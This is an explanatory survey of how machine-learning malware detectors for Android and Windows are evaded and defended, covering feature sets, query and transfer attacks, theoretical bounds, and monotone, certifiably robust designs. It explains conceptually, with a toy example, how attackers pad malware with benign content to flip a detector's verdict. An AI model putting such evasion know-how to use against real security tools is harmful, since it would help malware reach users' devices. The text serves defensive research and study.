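# Is any kind of machine-learning malware detector robust to evasion, and why is there no agreed defence?

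## How learned malware detectors work and what evasion means

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices it runs on. It may steal data, encrypt files for ransom or, on a phone, send text messages to premium-rate numbers owned by its author. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that match a known malicious file or a small family of related ones. Somebody must catch and analyse a sample before writing a signature for it, and millions of new samples appear every day, as Raff, Barker and colleagues noted in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Machine learning offered a possible way to keep up. A learned detector is trained on a large collection of programs that people or antivirus scanners have labelled malicious or benign (harmless). Training finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups, and the detector applies them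 to new programs.

Malware authors can also exploit those regularities by altering a malicious program until a detector labels it benign, while the program still works. Researchers call this evasion. They have spent more than a decade asking whether any kind of model resists it, and they have not agreed on a defence.

### Reading a file and running it

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. These records usually include calls to the operating system, edits to files and settings, new processes, and network traffic (Park and Yener, 2020, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*).

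Dynamic analysis is appealing because a program's behaviour is what makes it malicious. Raff and colleagues nevertheless avoided it because sandboxes need a lot of computing power, some malware detects the sandbox and changes its behaviour, and the sandbox may differ from the machine the malware was written for. Static analysis misses code that a program downloads or decrypts only while running, a limit that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) acknowledged for *Drebin*, their detector for Android phones. Anderson and Roth (2018) also note in *EMBER* that static detection is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every possible program. They still call it an important layer of protection because it can stop a malicious file before it runs. The best-known evasion experiments concern static detectors.

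### What a detector takes in

Most models work on numbers, so a detector usually has to turn a program into numbers. The numbers or strings it extracts are its features.

Drebin's features are strings taken from an Android app's compiled code and its manifest, a file that declares what the app needs. Arp and colleagues took four sets of strings from the manifest (hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system events it listens for) and four from the code (calls that need a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls often found in malware, and network addresses). Their 129,013 apps gave roughly 545,000 different strings. Each app becomes a list with one entry per string, 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all entries are 0. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call the format the de facto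 standard for Android and keep its 10,000 most informative strings.

EMBER, a public dataset and feature format, is the common choice for Windows programs. Anderson and Roth defined its eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the file's structure: the header, imported functions, exported functions, section properties, and general facts such as file size. The other three don't depend on that structure: counts of each byte value, a joint summary of byte values and local randomness, and statistics on readable text. Because a program can import any number of functions, hashing maps their names to a fixed set of 1,024 slots. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which describes each file with 2,568 numbers. It adds details of digital signatures, 76 informative text patterns, and 88 features for the warnings that malformed files trigger during parsing.

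Experts must design and maintain engineered features of this kind. Raff and colleagues avoided that work by building MalConv, a neural network that takes up to about two million raw bytes of a file. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but bytes with close values aren't necessarily similar in meaning, because the same value may be part of an instruction, a letter or an icon depending on context. MalConv therefore learns its own representation for each byte value. It then passes 128 filters over the file in windows of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response. The position of that response matters little, which suits a file format whose parts can appear in almost any order. However, a filter tuned to harmless-looking content will also respond to such content wherever an attacker manages to put it.

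### Model classes, and a toy detector

A model class is a family of learning methods whose decision functions share the same form. A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A *tree ensemble*, such as EMBER's standard detector, combines many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about features. A *neural network on features* passes the same features through layers of adjustable units, so the effect of one feature can depend on others. A *neural network on bytes*, such as MalConv, learns its own features from the file. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces how byte-based detectors have moved from filters like MalConv's to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A *language model* is a large network trained to predict text. It can serve as a detector by judging a program from a text version, such as its code or a list of its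 features. A transformer trained only to classify files has the same architecture but hasn't been trained on text.

A detector's input and its model class are separate choices. McFadden and colleagues, for example, trained seven detectors, from a linear model to several neural networks, on each of three Android feature sets. When an attack succeeds, the weakness may be in the features rather than the model. If an attacker could give a malicious app exactly the same features as a harmless one, every model trained on those features would classify the two the same way.

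The linear case is simple enough to work by hand. Drebin's score is just

$$f(x)=\sum_{s \in x} w_s ,$$

the sum of the weights $w_s$ of all the strings $s$ in app $x$, and the app counts as malware if the sum exceeds a threshold. For FakeInstaller, a family that secretly sends expensive text messages, the heaviest contributions came from a call that sends SMS (1.12) and the permission to send SMS (0.84). Now take a toy version with three kinds of feature and a constant, the bias:

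| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| App sends SMS | +3 |
| App reads contacts | +2 |
| Each common harmless library | −1 |
| Bias (always added) | −2 |

The detector flags an app as malware if its score is above 0. A malicious app that sends SMS and reads the contact list scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the detector flags it. If its author adds four common harmless libraries, the score falls to −1 and the detector labels the app benign, although it still sends the messages and reads the contacts. Three libraries would have been enough, because a score of 0 also counts as benign.

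The negative weights that the attacker exploits can also keep an honest app from being flagged. Like the malware, an honest messaging app sends SMS and reads contacts, but it also contains five common libraries, as large commercial apps tend to, and scores −2. Without the negative weights it would score 3, the same as the malware. Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added have to do without these weights.

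### Thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate, the share of harmless programs wrongly flagged, and report how much malware the detector catches at that rate. Drebin caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable for a phone because the average American smartphone held 41 apps in 2012.

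In other settings, a false-alarm rate of 1% is far too high. Suppose a company scans a million harmless files and a hundred malicious ones. At Drebin's rates, its analysts would get 94 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, and would soon stop checking them. Joyce and colleagues write that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Their tree ensemble, trained on 2.6 million recent files, catches 94.48% of malware at a rate of 1%. The original EMBER model caught more than 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%, according to its makers' figures cited in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). But the makers acknowledge that their dataset was easy, since a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged it.

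Keeping a detector's false positive rate low also helps the attacker. If the toy detector's threshold is raised from 0 to 2 so that it flags fewer harmless apps, it still catches the original malware, which scores 3. But the attacker now needs to add only one library to evade detection, instead of three.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion happens at test time, after the detector has been trained. The attacker changes the malicious program, not the detector. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns the wrong thing. A poisoner attacking the toy detector might add many SMS-sending apps labelled benign to the training set, which would shrink the +3 weight for all malware, not only the attacker's.

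Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write evasion as an optimisation problem. Let $z$ be the malicious program, $\Omega(z)$ the set of altered versions that the attacker can produce, $\Phi$ the procedure that extracts features, and $\hat f$ the attacker's estimate of the detector's scoring function. The attacker looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z' \in \Omega(z)} \hat f(\Phi(z')),$$

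the available version with the lowest estimated score. Two of these symbols carry most of the later disputes. How good $\hat f$ is depends on the attacker's knowledge, and how large $\Omega(z)$ is depends on what one can do to a program without breaking it.

### Why a program is not a picture

Much of the theory of evasion attacks was developed for images, where an attacker changes pixel values slightly so that a classifier gets the picture wrong but a person sees no difference. Any pixel value from 0 to 255 gives a valid image. Park and Yener point out that a program's bytes have the same range, but changing even one in the code section may corrupt an instruction or an argument and stop the program from working.

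The idea of a "small" change does not carry over well from images to programs either. For images, a limit on the size of the change approximates what a person would not notice. Hardly anyone looks at the bytes of an installed program, and an attacker who can add a few kilobytes unnoticed can often add a few megabytes. The natural limit for programs is more on what kinds of change are possible than on how large they are.

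*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general framework. The *feature space* holds the lists of numbers that the model works on, and the *problem space* holds the real programs. Computing a program's features is easy, but turning a list of features back into a program is hard, because many programs share one list and some lists belong to no working program. The toy attack took place in feature space, where it subtracted 4 from a sum. To carry it out, an attacker has to build an app that contains the libraries, installs, runs and still steals.

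Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a problem-space attack to state four constraints.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. Many attacks on malware detectors are additive, meaning they only add content. McFadden and colleagues explain that changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding some code or a permission, whereas changing it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

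*Preserved semantics* means that the altered program must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the requirement as a set of tests that both versions must pass. These tests can miss changes in behaviour that they don't cover.

*Plausibility* means that the result would look normal to a human analyst. It is the hardest of the four to check automatically. A small flashlight app with forty unrelated libraries might evade a model but still look suspicious to an analyst.

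*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the changes survive ordinary cleaning that involves no machine learning, such as removing code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues on this ground, because it added entries to the manifest and a defender could undo it by discarding unused permissions. If the four libraries in the toy example are never called, a cleaning step could remove them, and the score would return to 3.

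Changing a real program also changes features the attacker did not mean to change. To insert a call to some function, an attacker may have to insert the data it needs and the components it depends on, and these have features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If $x$ is the original feature list, $\delta$ the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ the side effects, the detector receives $x+\delta+\eta$. The attacker usually cannot compute $\eta$ in advance, and it can raise or lower the score. If one of the harmless libraries opens network connections and the toy detector gives this a weight of +1, adding that library would achieve nothing.

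By a theorem in the same paper, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. The converse also requires that the attacker can realise every permitted feature change in a real input, which is nearly true for images but generally not for working programs. A successful feature-space attack therefore shows a weakness in the model, but doesn't show that working malware can evade it. A proof that no feature-space attack exists would also rule out problem-space attacks, provided that the permitted changes cover everything an attacker could do to a program.

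### What "robust" has to specify

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected malware that the attack makes the detector classify as benign within a stated budget. The count must exclude malware that the detector already missed, because those misses would otherwise count as successes for the attacker.

The budget can limit the number of bytes altered, queries made or features changed. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows detectors, counts the bytes that an attack inserts or replaces and plots how many altered samples the detector still catches as that number grows. McFadden and colleagues allow the attacker twenty queries per sample, where each query means submitting a version and seeing the detector's verdict.

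Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker knows its features and weights, and often its training data. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may be a score or just the word "benign" or "malicious". Black-box attackers often train or obtain a substitute detector, called a surrogate, and use it to work out their changes to the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately use a white-box test, following the rule in cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

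The toy detector's attack success rate depends heavily on these choices. If the attacker knows the weights but may add at most two libraries, the rate on the sample malware is 0%, because the score only drops to 1. If the attacker may add three, the rate is 100%, even though the model is the same. An attacker who doesn't know which libraries carry negative weights may waste several attempts, so a limit of a few queries could lower the rate again.

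Real experiments show the same dependence. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, an attack with a budget of twenty queries succeeded on 96.6% of samples when the attacker's surrogate model matched the target's model type, features and training period. The same attack succeeded on an average of 78.8% across all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, most of which were mismatched. Readers can therefore check a paper's claim that a detector is "robust" only if the paper states the attack success rate, the attacker's knowledge and the budget.

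### Drift, and retraining against it

Detectors also fail without anyone attacking them directly. Software changes, so a model trained on last year's programs slowly goes out of date, a problem called concept drift. Raff and colleagues distinguish two causes: developers in general move to new tools and libraries, and malware authors deliberately change their programs to avoid detection. The second cause overlaps with evasion, and researchers can seldom tell from field data which of the two is responsible.

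Some detectors lose accuracy on newer programs faster than others. Ponte and colleagues trained thirty detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. On test files from the same period, EMBER's tree ensemble and MalConv both reached 0.99. On programs dated 2019 to 2022, the ensemble averaged 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. The later programs came from a different collection, which may explain some of the drop. Joyce and colleagues saw almost no decay in the first twelve weeks after their training data ended.

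A detector can score well on average and still do badly on difficult files. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had flagged when the files first appeared. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Their general detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 on these files mixed with harmless ones. Part of that gap arose because malware was much rarer in the second mixture, which lowers this measure. But the detector scored 0.90 on another test, where malware was rarer still and came from families absent from the training data. Rarity therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, and the files that the antivirus products missed were harder to detect. Nobody can tell from the data whether the people who wrote them were trying to evade a learned model.

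The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the detector. The main constraint is labelling, because even an expert may need a long time to decide whether a file is malicious. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed. At regular intervals, the detector's operators pick a small set of new samples whose classifications were least certain, have an analyst label them, and retrain with them. In the toy detector, these would be the apps that score close to 0. The malware with four added libraries scores −1, so an analyst might well review it. With ten libraries it would score −7, too far from 0 to seem uncertain, and would probably never be reviewed. Regular retraining also creates a new opportunity for poisoning, since Demontis and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to alter the data that a system collects while in operation.

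## What theory says about general attack methods and the choice of model

Most of the theory assumes a fixed detector, so it does not cover the changes that regular retraining makes. It concerns how much attackers must know, and how much work they must do, to find a version of their program that evades detection. The results matter to a defender who hopes to gain something by choosing one model class over another.

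### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to other harmful behaviour, such as encrypting files.

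Every detector must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a virus or fail to give an answer. Cohen's proof doesn't determine which of these failures a detector will have. For example, a detector that flags every program misses no viruses, but it is unusable.

The proof also does not make evasion easy. The program in it is contrived, since it has to run the whole detector and act on the result. The proof does not help an attacker turn existing ransomware into a version that a given detector misses, or estimate how much effort that would take.

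Guarantees against limited changes also remain possible. We can check whether adding two libraries could change a file's verdict using only the detector's arithmetic (one subtraction for the toy detector), without knowing what the program does when it runs.

### What an attack needs from its target

Attack methods differ mainly in the information they need about the detector, and this decides which model classes they reach.

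Some attacks need the gradient, which lists how fast the detector's score changes as each feature changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the weights. In a neural network, attackers can compute it with the same calculus used for training. They use it to find which of the permitted changes lower the score fastest. A decision tree's output stays flat until some feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined and can't guide an attacker. Even against a neural network, attackers who know which features they want must still build a working program that has them.

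Other attacks need only the detector's score. The attacker tries a change, checks whether the score fell, and builds on the changes that helped. This works on trees as well as networks because it doesn't depend on the model's inner workings. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) cites an earlier search of this type, loosely modelled on biological evolution, that found malicious PDF files which evade tree ensembles. These attacks require repeated queries, so an operator can make them harder by hiding the scores or limiting submissions.

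If the detector returns only "malicious" or "benign", attackers learn much less from each query. They learn something only by finding inputs on both sides of the boundary. In principle they can still do this against any model class, but the number of queries they need depends on the shape of the region the model labels malicious.

An attacker can also modify malware to evade a surrogate model, without querying the target, and hope that the evasion transfers to the target. The surrogate can be a neural network even if the target is a tree ensemble, so the target's lack of a gradient is not in itself an obstacle. A wrong guess about the target's features is a bigger obstacle. In their survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) conclude that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to the success of transfer attacks.

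### Models without a usable gradient

Gradient attacks are efficient, so researchers often test defences with them. A model without a usable gradient will pass such a test whether or not it is robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often this happens with image classifiers. They examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attackers but none proven to be. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks that allowed for this defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that each defence's makers had set. Used alone, the six had accuracies of 9% or less under attack. A defence that trained the network on attack images did not hide its gradients and kept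 an accuracy of 47%.

They also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, which should not happen, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case and so cannot be conclusive.

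These experiments used images, but the reasoning also applies to malware. Without a gradient, an attacker loses one way of searching for evasive inputs, but those inputs still exist.

Tree ensembles lack gradients by nature, and Kantchelian and colleagues worked out what it takes to evade them anyway. They looked for the smallest change that flips a verdict:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x),$$

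where $x$ is the original input, $c$ the classifier and $d$ a measure of how much has changed. In the worst case this is hard. They proved that merely finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a tree ensemble. Each clause of the problem becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, one false clause contributes −13, and the other twelve trees can't make up for it. The total is positive only if all the clauses hold, so anyone who could always find a positive input could solve every 3-SAT problem.

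However, trees learned from data are not built to make the search for an evasive change hard. Kantchelian and colleagues rewrote this search as a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that good commercial solvers can handle. A solver found the smallest evasive change for ordinary tree ensembles in acceptable time.

They then compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The two tree ensembles misread at most 0.25% of test images, yet they could be evaded with smaller changes than the other models under each of four measures of size. The comparison is a little unfair to the trees, because the solver found the true minimum change for them, while the figures for the neural network and one other model are only the best that an approximate search could find. Changes smaller than those reported may be enough to evade those two models.

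The way a tree ensemble is trained can evidently affect its robustness as much as the choice of a tree ensemble does. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a second boosted ensemble using more than 11 million evasive images, each with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. It became the hardest of all the models to evade by changing few pixels, and the solver could not finish the exact search in a day. But it was easier to evade than the original ensemble under the other three measures, which count how far pixel values move. For features that are only present or absent, two of those three measures reduce to counting changed features and the third becomes trivial, so an Android detector of Drebin's type would not face quite the same trade-off. In *TREANT* (2019), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues take a stated model of the attacker into account each time they grow a tree. They report ensembles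 that are accurate and nearly insensitive to evasion on three public datasets.

### What an attacker can learn from labels alone

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave the first general account of evasion by attackers who see only a classifier's decisions. In its example, a spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and every change to it makes it less useful to the spammer. The spammer knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The goal is to find a message that passes and is close to the ideal.

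Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear models with continuous features, a spammer can evade the filter at a cost as close to the minimum as desired. The number of queries needed is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the number of features rather than exponentially. The best strategy is to change only the feature whose weight is largest relative to the cost of changing it, so the rest of the filter hardly affects the attack.

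When a spam filter's features are only present or absent, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek nevertheless proved that, if all changes count equally, a spammer who doesn't fully understand the filter can use a polynomial number of queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts exactly two inputs as harmless. An attacker who starts with one of them can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. Such a classifier would be useless as a malware detector, but it proves that the difficulty of evasion depends on the form of the classifier.

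They tested the theory on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter tunes all the weights together to separate the two. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than necessary. A spammer choosing from 23,000 dictionary words typically needed 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words, these figures fell to about 25,000 and 10,000.

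In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many "good words", words typical of honest mail, a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Queries the spammer makes | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

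The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. It was much easier to evade for a spammer who could query it, because it gave some words very large weights, but slightly harder for one who could not. The first row overstates the spammer's success because it assumes the best of four word lists for each filter, and a spammer with no feedback would not know which to use. The list that needed 112 words against naive Bayes needed 735 against maximum entropy. Retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%.

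Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Adding "good words", which are typical of legitimate email, to spam reduced the amount that filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. After the filters were retrained on spam with such words added, they blocked about as much as before. But the test spam used the same word lists as the retraining spam, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining works against spammers who look for new words.

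*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear malware detectors, and neural networks whose inputs record which features are present, both begin by adding up a contribution from each feature. Adding harmless features can therefore cancel the evidence from malicious ones, just as adding good words does in spam. Trees split on individual features instead of summing them, so additions have to work differently against them.

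Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory from linear models to any classifier for which either the malicious or the harmless region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear models and detectors that treat everything outside a sphere of normal behaviour as suspicious. As in Lowd and Meek's work, the attacker wants an evasive input whose adversarial cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the minimum.

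If the size of a modification is the sum of the changes to each feature, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find close to the smallest change that evades detection, whether the malicious or the benign region is convex. Suppose the malicious region is convex. The inputs within a given distance of the original form a diamond-like body with two corners for each of the $D$ features. If all $2D$ corners are in the malicious region, so is everything between them, and no change of that size or smaller will work. If any corner is outside, it is an evasive input. The attacker repeats this test at different distances to close in on the minimum. With 1,000 features and ten rounds, this takes at most 20,000 queries.

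Measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the same region is far harder to search. The inputs within a given distance now form a round ball, which has no corners, and it takes a huge number of points to pin down its surface in many dimensions. Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For an attacker content with twice the minimum cost ($\epsilon = 1$), that is about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than $10^{62}$ for 1,000.

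This figure offers a defender little reassurance, because it applies to the search for a nearly minimal change, and a malware author may be happy with a large one. Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of how hard it is to alter a program. The polynomial results, however, overstate the attacker's abilities. They assume known features, noiseless answers and the freedom to submit any point in feature space, whereas a real attacker must submit working files. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles and add that many real attackers would also need to keep their queries inconspicuous.

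### Why attacks transfer

Attackers with a surrogate can avoid queries altogether, provided that what evades the surrogate also evades the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained when this happens. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss, a number that rises as the target gets a malicious sample more wrong, and let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's. If the attacker makes the best change of size $\epsilon$ against the surrogate, the target's loss rises by approximately

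$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert$ is the size of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. An attacker who knows the target exactly has $\theta = 0$ and gets the full effect. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, the attacker gets half of it, and at 90 degrees nothing. The formula assumes that both models have gradients and that the loss is nearly linear over the range of the change.

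A defender can influence the size of the gradient. Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model, making the simpler one by penalising large weights more heavily or otherwise smoothing the model. The simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to evade. It was also the better surrogate on average, because its loss varied less from one training sample to the next, and an attack that depends on the quirks of one sample seldom works on other models. On handwritten digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. These comparisons hold only within one kind of model, so a linear model with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to evade.

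Random forests, a type of tree ensemble, were vulnerable to attacks on images of digits but much more robust on Android apps. On digits, attacks made against other models transferred to them easily. The attack altered nearly every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross some threshold on every path through every tree. For example, one tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the result. On Android apps described by Drebin's features, the attacker could only add features, and at most 30 of them, which seldom affected all the trees.

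But Demontis and colleagues attacked the forests only through surrogates. A direct attack on the forests, such as the exact optimisation by Kantchelian and colleagues, might have found evasive additions that the transferred attacks missed.

### Does the choice of model matter?

Some general method can be used against every model class, which might suggest that the defender's choice of class makes no difference. Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry that supports this view: one successful method is enough to break a defence, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed". In their survey, Li and colleagues found no single defence that solves the problem. And if making a hundred additions is little harder for an attacker than making ten, a model that forces the attacker to make a hundred offers little protection.

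The inference still fails, because knowing that an evasive version of a program exists doesn't tell us how hard it is to find. Lowd and Meek's two filters used the same features and the same linear form, but after tens of thousands of queries, evading one took three times as many added words as evading the other. Even if adding words takes no effort, making queries does, and an operator who notices and blocks a sender after a few hundred submissions keeps attackers from finding the evasions of either filter that need the fewest added words.

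Models can also differ in whether they can be evaded at all under a given set of permitted changes. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that if attackers can only add features, and adding features never lowers the detector's score, then no number of additions can change a verdict from "malicious" to "benign". Their definition of robustness limits the kinds of change but not their size, so the guarantee holds even if adding features takes no effort. It no longer holds if attackers can also remove features that raised the score.

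These results don't support a fixed ranking of model classes. Tree ensembles were the easiest to evade in Kantchelian and colleagues' tests on digits but among the hardest in Demontis and colleagues' tests on Android apps, which permitted different changes and used a different attack method. A fair comparison has to permit the same changes for every model and attack each one with a method suited to it. It also needs a realistic list of what attackers can do to a program. Li and colleagues find that effective defences often require the defender to know that list, and they give this as one reason good defences are so hard to design.

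## Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added

An additive attack succeeds only if some addition lowers the detector's score. A monotone detector rules this out by its form. If $S$ is the set of features in a program, $o$ is any set of features that an attacker adds, and $f$ is the detector's score, then

$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S).$$

Malware that the detector flags therefore stays flagged when an attacker adds content to it, even if the attacker knows the whole model, and nobody has to verify this for each file.

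The toy detector breaks the condition because each common library has a weight of −1. If its makers forbid negative weights, the library weight becomes 0, and the malware keeps its score of 3 however many libraries are added. But the honest messaging app now scores 3 as well. Changing the bias from −2 to −5 would lower both scores to 0, which would clear the malware along with the honest app. The detector needs another sign of malice that the honest app lacks. If the malware contains a premium-rate phone number, a new feature for such numbers with a weight of +2 would raise the malware's score to 2 and leave the honest app at 0.

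Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that during training, harmless features still help to set the bias, which determines how much malicious evidence the detector requires. The weights of these features go to 0, so their presence in a file doesn't affect the verdict after training.

### Why every robust detector can take this form

Gimenez and colleagues put the idea in a general setting that is not limited to additions. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ using a set $M$ of permitted changes. With a feature extractor $\phi$ and a threshold $\tau$, a detector $f$ is robust if

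$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau .$$

Permitted changes cannot lower a detector's score if they never lower any feature and the score never falls when features rise.

A monotone model can guarantee that adding content won't lower its score only if adding content never lowers the features it uses. EMBER's features include the share of each character in a file's readable text, which can fall. If a character makes up 100 of 1,000 characters, an attacker who adds 1,000 other characters cuts its share from 10% to 5%. A monotone model that uses this feature therefore loses the guarantee.

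Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function. The preprocessing step computes the detector's own score as the new feature. The remaining function passes that score on unchanged, so it is monotone. The argument has a small gap because it assumes that permitted changes never lower a robust detector's score, while the definition protects only the verdict. For example, a score could fall from 10 to 5 and still exceed a threshold of 3. Using the verdict (0 or 1) in place of the score closes the gap.

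So designers lose nothing in principle by considering only monotone detectors, provided they find the right preprocessing. The theorem doesn't help them find it, because the proof derives the preprocessing from a robust detector that already exists. Researchers have either chosen suitable features by hand or tried to learn them from examples of attacks.

### Choosing the features by hand

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained a malware detector under the constraint that no feature may lower its score (*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, 2018). They used boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. Their data covered 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products on each file.

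Much of their work went into choosing features. For each of 13 categories, they asked in which direction an attacker could easily change it, and they kept 8. They dropped the network addresses that a program contacts, since its author can simply use another server. They kept imported functions and file operations, because removing one may break the malware.

Incer and colleagues first had to redefine some features. An attacker can easily switch from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another, which lowers one feature and raises another, so they merged all packers into a single feature. They also recorded the *absence* of each trusted digital signature instead of its presence. An attacker can strip a signature from a file but can hardly obtain one from a company such as Microsoft, so changing this feature can only make the file look more suspicious. The detector can therefore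 still use signatures as evidence that a file is harmless, though few other signs of harmlessness are this hard to fake.

Averaged over five test dates, the monotone trees caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. Ordinary trees with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference "the cost of security", but it reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the feature set, which was about twice as large for the ordinary trees.

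Fleshman and colleagues imposed the same kind of constraint on models that read raw bytes, by setting weights to 0 whenever they became negative during training. One was a linear model that looks for six-byte sequences. Appending the 41 most harmless-looking sequences to malware always evaded the ordinary version of this model but never the constrained one. The constraint lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 95.5% to 91.1%.

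The other model was MalConv, where the guarantee unexpectedly failed. An attack that appended an unused section evaded ordinary MalConv on 95.4% of files and the constrained version on 0.6%, although the theory predicted 0%. The paper traces the failure to padding. MalConv pads shorter files to a fixed length with a special value, and malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the model had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. An appended section replaced some of the padding, so adding content to the file removed evidence from the detector's input. Even random bytes had this effect. The paper proposes fixing the padding's representation at zero.

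*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) cites three other studies that found the constrained MalConv still vulnerable to appended content. The paper's own detector also has non-negative weights, but it represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another. It resisted the additions tested, but it averages its evidence over all the functions, so non-negative weights don't guarantee that its score won't fall when functions are added. For example, two functions with values 4 and 2 average 3, and adding four functions with value 0 lowers the average to 1.

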